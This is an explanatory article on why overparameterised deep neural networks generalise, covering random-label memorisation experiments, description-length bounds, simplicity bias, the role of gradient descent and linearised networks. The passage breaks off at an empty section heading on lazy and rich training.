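# Why deep neural networks generalise: explanations from interpretability research

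## Why it is puzzling that large networks generalise

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. A network generalises when it does well on data that played no part in its training. People train networks for this ability, since the training data already come with answers. Large networks generalise well in practice, which is puzzling because many of them have enough parameters to memorise every training example, and statistical theory long predicted that a model with that much freedom would fail on new data.

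### Networks and training

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, adds a second list of numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. With the ReLU, layer k computes hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where h₀ is the input. The numbers in hₖ are the network's activations at that layer, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A final set of weights turns the last activations into outputs, such as one score for each category of image, in which case the category with the highest score is the network's answer. The weights and biases are called the parameters.

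Even a network that is tiny by current standards can have more than a million parameters. Take one whose input is a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 2,352 numbers. A single hidden layer of 512 units has 2,352 × 512 weights and 512 biases, and ten output scores add another 5,130 parameters, for a total of 1,209,866.

Training starts from random parameters θ. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step against the gradient, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. The training error is the fraction of training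 examples that the network gets wrong. The test error is the fraction it gets wrong on held-out examples from the same source, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

If the network above trains on 50,000 images, it has about 24 parameters for each image. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning it can fit its training data exactly in many different ways. Each exact fit is called an interpolating solution. These solutions all give the same answers on the training images but can give very different answers on other images, so something must make training settle on one that generalises. Researchers call this the inductive bias of the learning method, but the term is only a label for what needs to be explained.

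### The random-label experiments

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks can memorise their data in real training or only in theory. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Then they trained ordinary networks on these labels without changing the settings. The random labels have no relation to the images, so the best possible test accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing.

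| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
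| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and took only a small constant factor longer to do so than to learn the real ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on test images. The networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 training data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, while the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were evidently learning the pattern in the remaining correct labels and storing the random ones in the same weights.

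The figures in the table come from training without regularisation, the family of techniques that push a model towards simpler solutions, for instance by penalising large weights. The networks reached most of their test accuracy without it, although it was the obvious explanation for why large networks generalise. Adding random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where the full set of techniques raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. Still, 59.80% is about six hundred times the accuracy of guessing, and the ImageNet network could fit over 90% of the random labels even with two regularisers.

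In a later experiment, Attri and Guth (2026, *Memorization in image classification*) trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, each from a different random initialisation. Having memorised the same labels, the networks agreed on the training images, but on new images they disagreed with one another while growing more confident. Twenty networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on new images too. This suggests that true labels largely determine a network's predictions on new images, whereas with random labels those predictions depend on the initialisation.

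The memorising networks may not be plain lookup tables. If a network stored each image separately, the number of passes it needed to learn a label would not depend on how many other images were in the training set. Unexpectedly, networks need fewer passes when there are more images, and Attri and Guth do not know why. By the curve they fitted, a network needs roughly 59 passes to learn 95% of 3,125 random labels, but only about 36 to learn the same share of 50,000.

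### Why the size of the model class cannot be the explanation

The classical account of generalisation goes through counting. Take one function, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its error on n random examples is a sample average, and the chance that this average understates the true error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Training, however, picks its function after seeing the data, so a guarantee has to cover every function on offer at once. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one misleads by more than t is at most N times larger. Set that chance equal to some small δ, solve for t, and the result is a bound which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, give in a slightly looser form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

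generalisation gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The bound explains much of why small models generalise. If N is modest and n is large, low training error guarantees low test error, whichever function training picks.

For the small Inception network, with 32 bits for each of its 1,649,402 parameters, N can be as large as 2 to the power of 52.8 million, so ln N is about 36.6 million. Dividing by 50,000 examples gives 732 (any reasonable δ makes a negligible difference), and taking the square root gives a bound of 27. This bound is uninformative because error is a fraction, so the gap can never be more than 1. The measured gap on true labels was 0.14. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with this formula would require about 3.7 billion training images. Even with one bit per parameter, the bound would be 4.8.

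The best-known measure that improves on a raw count is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. It replaces ln N in the bound, with an extra factor of ln n. For ReLU networks, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives bounds of roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers times a logarithm. That is far above 50,000 for every network in the table, and once the VC dimension reaches n, the generalisation bound is at least √(ln n), or 3.3 here. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n points of d numbers each, which is enough for a VC dimension of at least n. For CIFAR-10, 2n + d is 102,352 weights, under a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

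The random-label experiment shows that replacing 27 and 3.3 with figures from a sharper measure of capacity would not make the approach work. A bound that holds for every function in the Inception class, whatever the labels, must also hold for the network trained on random labels. That network had a gap of 0.90 with 50,000 examples, so no theorem that ignores the labels can guarantee a gap below 0.2 for the whole class with that many examples.

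Counting only the functions that gradient descent can reach does not help either, because gradient descent also reached the memorising solutions with the same settings. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model could change if one training example were swapped, has the same problem because its definition takes the worst case over all labels. Any explanation that would apply equally well to the random-label run is wrong, or at least incomplete.

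*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, an essay on the state of the theory, attributes the failure of generalisation guarantees to worst-case reasoning. A class may contain a million good functions that fit the data, but one bad function that also fits is enough to ruin the guarantee, even if training never goes near it. When Zhang and colleagues republished their work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they listed many newer, tighter bounds but still judged a full mathematical account out of reach. By then researchers also knew about double descent, in which adding parameters beyond the point of perfect fit often lowers the test error again, roughly the opposite of what counting parameters would suggest. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes adapting the random-label test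 to gauge how much each layer memorises, by attaching small random-label predictors to the network.

### No free lunch

If labels are random, no learner can predict the ones it hasn't seen better than chance. For example, three bits give eight possible inputs, which can be labelled with 0 or 1 in 256 ways. If a learner sees the labels of six inputs, exactly four of the 256 labellings match them. For each of the two remaining inputs, two of those four labellings have a 0 and two have a 1, so any guess is right half the time on average.

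This is a small example of the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all two-category problems (recounted in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). In a second version, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly although another learner does perfectly. People often cite these theorems to argue that each problem needs a specially designed method.

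Goldblum and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the theorem, one that seems better. The theorem gives every possible labelling the same weight, and nearly all possible labellings are patternless. They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. The chance that a random string has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is less than one in 500,000. Writing down the CIFAR-10 training labels naively takes about 166,000 bits, but Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode them in far fewer, even counting the bits needed to describe the network. They could therefore rule out, with very high confidence, that the labels are a typical draw from the theorem's uniform distribution.

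The theorem does not forbid generalisation on real data, but it does rule out a complete explanation based only on networks. The same Inception network generalises on one set of labels and fails on another because the labels differ. Some of the relevant structure in the data is known, at least in outline. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point to regularities that many kinds of data share, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in most languages, and the way images and sentences are both made of parts that contain smaller parts.

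### Three questions

The puzzle comes apart into three questions, and most of the proposed explanations are really answers to one or two of them.

1. Which functions can a network represent compactly, that is, with only a small part of its capacity?
2. Which of the functions that fit the training data does training select?
3. Why do the selected functions suit real data?

It is easy to credit training with generalisation that comes from the architecture. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) separate the two with a thought experiment. They replace gradient descent with a uniformly random choice among all parameter settings that fit the training data. No computer could do this for a large network, but it can be analysed mathematically. Suppose a small ReLU network of width w and depth d could produce the labels. Then a randomly chosen network of much larger width W and depth D that fits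 the n training examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound based on the large network's VC dimension would have something like W²D² in place of wdWD. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000 and W²D² is 100 million.

If a large network's weights are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training data, the network is likely to generalise because the settings that generalise take up most of the volume. A small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways. Once the connections from the spare units into the small network are close to zero, the spare units' other weights can take almost any value without changing the output. Given enough data, settings that fit the training data but fail elsewhere take up much less room. In this idealised case, generalisation doesn't depend on the training algorithm favouring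 some solutions over others. It depends on what networks can represent compactly and on the assumption that the data have a compact explanation. Real training does not sample solutions uniformly, so the theorem does not establish what gradient descent does. It does show that large networks can generalise even if gradient descent has no special preference for solutions that generalise.

### What looking inside a network could add

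Test error, the standard measure of generalisation, is a very good predictor of how well a network will do on more data of the same kind, but it explains little about why. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then of Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that a model's performance on held-out data is quite precise, but that as an explanation "it is essentially silent". For example, if every ship in a test set is at sea, a network that recognises ships by the shape of the hull and one that relies on the water around them could get identical scores. Those scores would show that training had selected an adequate function in each case, but not which function it was.

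Interpretability research studies the internal workings of trained networks to find out which function training has selected. Its mechanistic branch looks for features, which are the properties of the input that a network represents, and for the circuits of connected units that compute with them. If this succeeds, researchers can describe the selected function in terms that a person can check. They can then ask whether networks express that function compactly, and what in the data makes it work. Simon and colleagues point out that the conditions for such a study are unusually good, because experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they know the exact equation that drives the training. The obstacle is the complexity of the trained network.

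Describing a trained network does not by itself explain how training produced it. Simon and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with interpretability as the biology of deep learning and "learning mechanics" as its physics. Learning mechanics would be a mathematical theory of training that predicts coarse quantities, such as the error or the overall statistics of the weights, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Interpretability is currently mostly qualitative and relies on human judgement, and its researchers have no agreed definition of a mechanism. Learning mechanics is quantitative, but it works at too low a level to explain what any part of a network means.

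Interpretability research and the theory of training can each supply something the other lacks. Interpretability researchers routinely assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a theory of training could predict when that should be true. It could also explain why a given circuit forms. Simon and colleagues compare this to the role of evolution in biology, where an organ's history explains its structure. Interpretability research, in turn, provides definite findings about networks trained on structured data. Theorists badly need these findings because much of their work has assumed data far simpler than any used in practice.

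Theorists have proposed a physics of deep learning, but it is still at an early stage. Its two main solvable models are networks without the nonlinear step between layers, which can only compute linear functions of their input, and methods that fit the data with features fixed in advance rather than learned. The networks that interpretability researchers study both compute nonlinear functions and learn features, and there is so far no general theory of such networks.

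## Simplicity as an explanation of generalisation

One proposed explanation of generalisation is that, of the many functions that fit a training set, training tends to select a simple one. If the true relation between inputs and labels is also simple, the selected function will probably be right about new inputs. This version of Occam's razor doesn't require examining the network's internals, and it applies to any method that fits data, including methods much older than deep learning.

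### A polynomial with the same behaviour

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues from this generality that the puzzle is less deep than its reputation suggests. His main example is the polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅₀x¹⁵⁰. It can pass through any 151 points, but without further constraints it usually swings wildly between them. Wilson keeps every term but adds a penalty of γʲwⱼ² to the loss for each coefficient wⱼ, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the loss on the x term and 1,024 on the x¹⁰ term.

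When the data lie on a straight line, many polynomials fit them, and the penalty on high-order terms steers the fit to the line or close to it. When the data are pure noise, no low-order curve fits, so the model uses high-order terms despite the penalty and its curve passes through every point. The same model therefore generalises from structured data and memorises noise, as the image networks of Zhang and colleagues did. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, which ranks solutions without excluding any. On three regression problems, he compared a second-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one, and a 15th-order one with the penalty. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every training set size.

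This behaviour is usually called benign overfitting, but researchers use the term in two senses. Wilson uses it to mean that a model with the capacity to fit noise still generalises from structured data. In the stricter sense, a model fits every label in a noisy training set, including the wrong ones, and still predicts almost as well as the best possible predictor. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* describes conditions under which linear models can do this. Most of the variation in the inputs must lie in few enough directions to estimate from the data, and the label noise must be spread too thinly to obscure the signal.

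Image networks mostly do not memorise harmlessly in the strict sense, since their test error rises with the share of random labels. Wilson shows the same steady rise for a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Madhow and Wang study ReLU networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data. They prove that if a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error is at most about Wε for a network of width W, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their proof takes a small accurate network and adds units that output a narrow spike at each mislabelled example and zero almost everywhere else, so the network fits the wrong labels while its other answers hardly change. At a width of 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem therefore shows how harmless memorisation is possible, but it does not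 predict how much wrong labels will raise a real network's error.

### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls as a model gets bigger, then rises to a peak near the size where the model can just fit the training data, then falls again. Wilson credits Belkin and colleagues with introducing the effect to modern machine learning in 2019, using random forests, models with random fixed features, and two-layer networks. Nakkiran and colleagues showed it in deep networks in 2020. Physicists had described it as early as 1989.

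Wilson shows that test loss follows a similar curve in two models. One is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on the 100-category dataset CIFAR-100 at increasing layer widths. The other is a linear model in which every feature is the right answer plus independent random noise.

A linear model with n training examples and d features usually cannot fit the data exactly when d is below n. When d equals n, only one setting of the weights fits, and it has to reproduce all the noise in the data, often with huge weights that make predictions on other inputs inaccurate. When d is above n, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Extra features help this solution because it can spread its weight over them. In Wilson's example, putting a weight of 1/100 on each of 100 noisy copies of the answer cuts the variance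 of the noise to a hundredth of that in a single copy.

Wilson compares the linear model with the ResNet by their effective dimensionality, the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) over all directions in parameter space, where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i and α is a constant. A steeply curved direction adds almost 1 and a nearly flat one adds almost nothing, so the sum counts the parameters that the data determine. As either model grows, its effective dimensionality rises until the model fits the training data perfectly, then falls together with the test loss, so a very large network has fewer effective parameters than a medium-sized one.

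Double descent depends on more than model size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes it to well-chosen inductive biases, and cites work in which the test error can have any number of peaks, depending on how the data and the learning method interact. Adding parameters makes more solutions available, which helps if training picks better ones from among them.

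### A bound based on description length

The classical bound fails for large networks because it divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among all N functions in the class. Nothing requires an equal division. Before seeing any data, give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δP(h). Setting exp(−2nt²), the classical limit for a single function, equal to δP(h) and solving for the gap t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

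R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

R(h) is the error on new data from the same source, R̂(h) is the training error, and n is the number of training examples. The guarantee for h depends on the weight that h received in advance, not on how many functions the class contains.

A natural choice of P gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. If C(h) is the number of bits needed to write h in a code fixed in advance, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h), where the second term accounts for marking where the description ends. The bound is easy to apply, since one can train a network by any method, compress it, and measure the size of the file. The table shows the result for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.05.

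| What the code has to describe | Bits | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| The small Inception network, 32 bits per parameter | 52.8 million | 19 |
| Any function that reproduces random labels for all the images | about 166,000 or more | 1.07 |
| A network compressed to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| A network compressed to 2,800 bits | 2,800 | 0.14 |

In the 10,000-bit case, 10,000 × ln 2 is 6,931, the end marker adds 18 and ln(1/δ) adds 3, for a total of 6,952. Dividing this by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.26. If this network got 5% of its training images wrong, its error on new images would be at most 31% (5% + 26%).

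The row for random labels shows why the random-label experiment doesn't undermine this bound as it did the classical one. Anyone who has the images and the function can work out the labels, so a description of the function can't be much shorter than the labels, and random labels can't be compressed. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a network that has memorised them. It is still demanding, since the last row shows that matching the Inception network's measured gap of 0.14 would take a file of 350 bytes. Even so, Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, for a model with millions of parameters.

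PAC-Bayes bounds refine this approach to cover a distribution Q of functions instead of a single one. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far Q departs from P, the weights assigned to functions in advance. Suppose P is uniform over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parameter settings and 2⁹⁰⁰ of them fit the data equally well. Naming one setting takes 1,000 bits, but drawing one at random from those that fit takes only 100, because it doesn't matter which of them comes up.

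This gives a reason to care about flat minima, solutions at which the parameters can move a little without much increase in the loss. A flat solution tolerates rounding, so it needs fewer bits. But flatness depends on how the parameters are written down. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged and alters the curvature of the loss. Wilson accepts that it is easy to construct flatter solutions that generalise no better, and still regards the link as more than an accidental correlation. (The local learning coefficient, a count of the parameters that effectively matter near a solution, does not have this defect.)

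For language models, Wilson cites further work by Lotfi and colleagues that reached informative bounds for models with billions of parameters. They had to adapt the theory because the loss on a single token has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent. Some of the recent bounds get tighter as models grow, since larger models compress better after training. An informative bound shows that the compressed model has learned something that carries over to unseen text from the same source. It does not cover text from other sources or explain why training produced a compressible model. Many language models have fewer parameters than training tokens, as Wilson notes, so the original puzzle about overparameterised networks does not arise for them in the same form.

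*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* raises the broader objection that a bound is a poor candidate for a scientific explanation, because it is a theorem and no experiment could refute it. Researchers can, however, test whether a measure of complexity ranks networks correctly. Many of the measures in published bounds have failed that test, some by ranking networks in roughly the wrong order. The description-length bound is best read as saying that networks generalise if they are compressible and fit their data. Explaining why trained networks are compressible takes a different kind of evidence.

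### Random parameters and simple functions

One candidate explanation lies in the parameter-function map, which matches each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how unevenly the settings are distributed among functions. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express nearly all of them. They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

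If the map gave every function the same probability, that probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Instead, the probability of the function ranked r was close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured each function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and testing how far a standard compression method could shorten it. The probabilities stayed within an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the measured complexity and a and b are constants of the map. They found a similar correlation between simplicity and probability for a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

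Such a correlation could be a side effect of whatever makes networks generalise. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They used a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs and tanh units, in which larger random initial weights weaken the bias. They trained it on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested it on the rest. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the network generalised well if the target function was simple. With a standard deviation of 8, it did much worse on simple targets, and neither version did well on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among all functions fitting the 64 examples did no better than chance.

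Even the worse network had a strong bias towards simple functions, producing the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 50 would together be about 33,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. In the network with small initial weights, the two factors nearly cancelled. A bias therefore has to be extremely strong to make a practical difference, and ordinary networks happen to have one of about the right strength.

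Larger initial weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the map. To account for this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in untrained networks by how well functions of that complexity could fit the data. For both sizes of initial weights, the result closely matched the functions that trained networks reached over 1,000 runs. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), also covers small training sets from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Larger initial weights went with more complex functions and worse generalisation on these too, but the networks were too big for the full calculation.

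### Training without gradients

If the map supplies the whole preference, the training method should hardly matter. The rival claim is that gradient descent supplies the preference. Early evidence favoured the map. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, the image network VGG13 generalised far better than a linear model under all thirteen training methods tested, including two that do not follow the gradient. Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested guess-and-check, which draws random parameters until a network classifies every training example correctly. With very few training examples, its test accuracy was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. Wilson cites this result as evidence that generalisation does not need the biases of the optimiser.

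Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They repeated it with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the initial weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, the average for gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess-and-check barely changed.

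The original weights were too large and produced large outputs, so the loss became tiny as soon as the predicted labels were right. The gradient then nearly vanished, and training stopped with the decision boundary still close to the training images. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem because rescaling a layer of Peleg and Hein's ReLU network doesn't change which category scores highest. They also started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found, and this improved almost all of them.

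In this small task, the architecture and the data raise accuracy from 50% to about 83%, and gradient descent removes most of the remaining error, so neither explanation is enough on its own. The experiment can't show how much each contributes in realistic training, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A random labelling matches 16 binary labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and Peleg and Hein could not go beyond 32 images.

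They also found that wider networks did better under gradient descent but not under guess-and-check, which counts against the idea that widening helps by increasing the share of good solutions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reports a sharper contrast in matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the layers multiply together to form a matrix that must match partial data. As the width grows, guess-and-check provably falls to chance level, while gradient descent keeps working.

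This is compatible with the theorem of Madhow and Wang, by which randomly chosen networks generalise if a small network explains the data. Their bound grows with the width of the large network, so for a fixed number of examples it too becomes uninformative once the network is wide enough. The argument relies on having enough examples. A network with true error t fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so the volume of bad solutions that fit the data is expected to shrink exponentially as n grows, while the volume of good solutions stays above a minimum guaranteed by the small network. That minimum depends on whether the small network still computes nearly the same function after small changes to its weights, so the argument also relies on flatness, in a more careful form.

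The evidence on depth conflicts. Guess-and-check improves with depth in matrix factorisation, but Peleg and Hein found that deeper networks did worse under guess-and-check and the same or worse under gradient descent. They attribute this to the architecture, and because they used so few images, they do not claim that depth is harmful in general. A bias of deeper networks may suit some kinds of target but not others.

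### How gradient descent treats noise

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, derive a way that gradient descent could contribute to generalisation. Let v be a pattern of errors across the training examples, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each training output responds to each parameter. A gradient step changes the parameters in proportion to Jᵀv. If Jᵀv is zero, the errors' effects on the parameters cancel, so neither the parameters nor any predictions change. Litman and Guo extend this from one step to a whole training run. Error patterns that training never reduces form what they call the reservoir, and those it does reduce form the signal channel. They prove that label noise in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction.

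Noise can also enter the signal channel. A real regularity there pushes the parameters the same way in every batch of examples, so its effect grows in proportion to training time T, whereas random differences between batches partly cancel and their effect grows only as √T. Noise in the labels also leaves a systematic push because training reuses the same examples, but under a stability assumption this push shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

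Many earlier results of this type hold only if J barely changes during training, which is unrealistic for networks that learn features. But Litman and Guo prove that, for squared loss, the change in test predictions over a training run is a linear function of the change in training predictions, however much J changes. In their experiment, JJᵀ changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and the predicted test changes correlated with the actual ones at 0.991, with a relative error of 0.165. They also turn the theory into a training rule that updates a parameter only when its average gradient over a batch is large compared with the variation between examples.

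On this account, double descent occurs because noise moves between the reservoir and the signal channel as the network grows past the point of perfect fit, and overfitting is benign when the noise is in the reservoir. The explanation of benign overfitting looks incomplete, because the exact result covers only errors that training leaves in place, and a network that fits every noisy label exactly has none. For such a network, whether overfitting is benign depends on how weakly the fitted noise carries over to new inputs. The theory also does not explain why the regularities in real images or text lie in directions that training moves quickly.

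### Whether "simple" depends on the language

The main objection to this approach is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of an interpreter, which lets a program in one language run in the other. But this limit may be too large to be useful. An interpreter of 10,000 bits would raise the 10,000-bit network's bound from 0.26 to 0.37. A contrived language could even have a one-bit command that outputs the random CIFAR-10 labels, which would make the memorising network extremely simple. And if "simple" just means "the kind of function that networks tend to learn", the explanation is circular.

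For the bound, a good reply is that the language must be fixed before the data arrive. A language fixed in advance is extremely unlikely to have a short command for labels drawn at random later. Wilson stresses that any prior is valid, including one unrelated to how the network was trained. A bad choice makes the bound loose but never false. If a bound in an ordinary language turns out to be tight, we have learned something about the network and the data.

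Another reply is that Bayesian inference favours simple models even if nobody defines simplicity. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) takes this argument from the physicist David MacKay. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over four possible labellings of the data and another over 256. If the actual labelling is among the four, the narrower model gave it a probability of 1/4 and the broader one 1/256, so the evidence favours the narrower model by 64 to 1. This is correct, but it favours concentrated predictions of any kind. A model that spread its probability evenly over four patternless labellings would gain the same advantage if one of them came up. The result therefore depends on the choice of models instead of the choice of language.

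The experiments on Boolean functions are less open to the charge of circularity, because their measure of complexity comes from data compression and is defined independently of networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained similar results using the size of the smallest logical expression for a function and two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. The measures correlate but do not agree completely, and it is not yet known which best captures the regularities of the real world. Mingard and colleagues also made generalisation worse by weakening the bias towards simple functions, so the claim that networks have this bias is one that an experiment could have refuted.

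Even with a suitable measure of simplicity, the simplest function that fits the training data may be the wrong one. If ships in the training images always appear at sea, "surrounded by water" may well be a shorter description of them than anything about hulls. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues more generally that a very simple solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades probably relies on superficial cues that happen to work in the training data. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it only covers new data from the same source as the training data.

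Simplicity in this sense also leaves out much of what is distinctive about deep networks. A polynomial with a penalty and a Gaussian process with a fixed measure of similarity both show benign overfitting without learning features. Wilson lists representation learning among the ways in which deep learning does differ from other methods. Mingard and colleagues think their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation.

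## Feature learning and how it differs from fitting with fixed features

The features of a polynomial are the powers of x, and training only sets the weight of each one. Training a deep network also adjusts its early layers, whose activations are the features that the later layers use, so the network can learn its own features. Theorists study what this adds by comparing a network with a copy whose features stay fixed from the start of training.

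### Freezing the features

The copy comes from a standard approximation in calculus. Over a short distance a smooth curve is close to its tangent line, and in the same way a network's output is close to a linear function of its parameters while they stay near their starting values. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x and θ₀ stands for the random starting parameters, the linearised network is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

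Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly the output for x responds to each parameter at the start of training. The formula is linear in θ, though usually not in x, so it describes a linear model with one feature per parameter. These features depend only on x and θ₀, so training cannot change them.

In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) write out the features for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x). The derivative with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x), the activation of unit i with its random starting weights. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)x. For a ReLU, this is the input multiplied by aᵢ if the unit is active and zero otherwise. With 512 units and 2,352 input numbers, there are about 1.2 million features, none of which depends on the labels.

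Now take one small step of gradient descent on half the squared error. The parameters change by ηΣ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))∇f(xᵢ), summed over the training examples, so the output for any input x changes by

ηΣ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name. A kernel measures similarity between inputs, and this one determines how much an error on one example changes the prediction for another. The formula holds approximately for any network at any moment of training. In a linearised network K also stays constant, which makes the whole run predictable. The part of the error along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), and training ends at the interpolating solution closest to the starting parameters. The inductive bias of such a network is therefore known exactly and fixed before training uses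 any labels.

Jacot and colleagues proved that ordinary networks behave like models with fixed features as their layers become infinitely wide. If the output of a network with n hidden units is (1/√n)Σaᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the activation of unit i and each aᵢ is +1 or −1, then changing every hᵢ by aᵢ/√n raises the output by exactly 1. With 10,000 units, each activation changes by only 0.01. As n grows, the change in each unit goes to zero, so in the limit the hidden layer represents its inputs as it did before training.

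### Lazy and rich training

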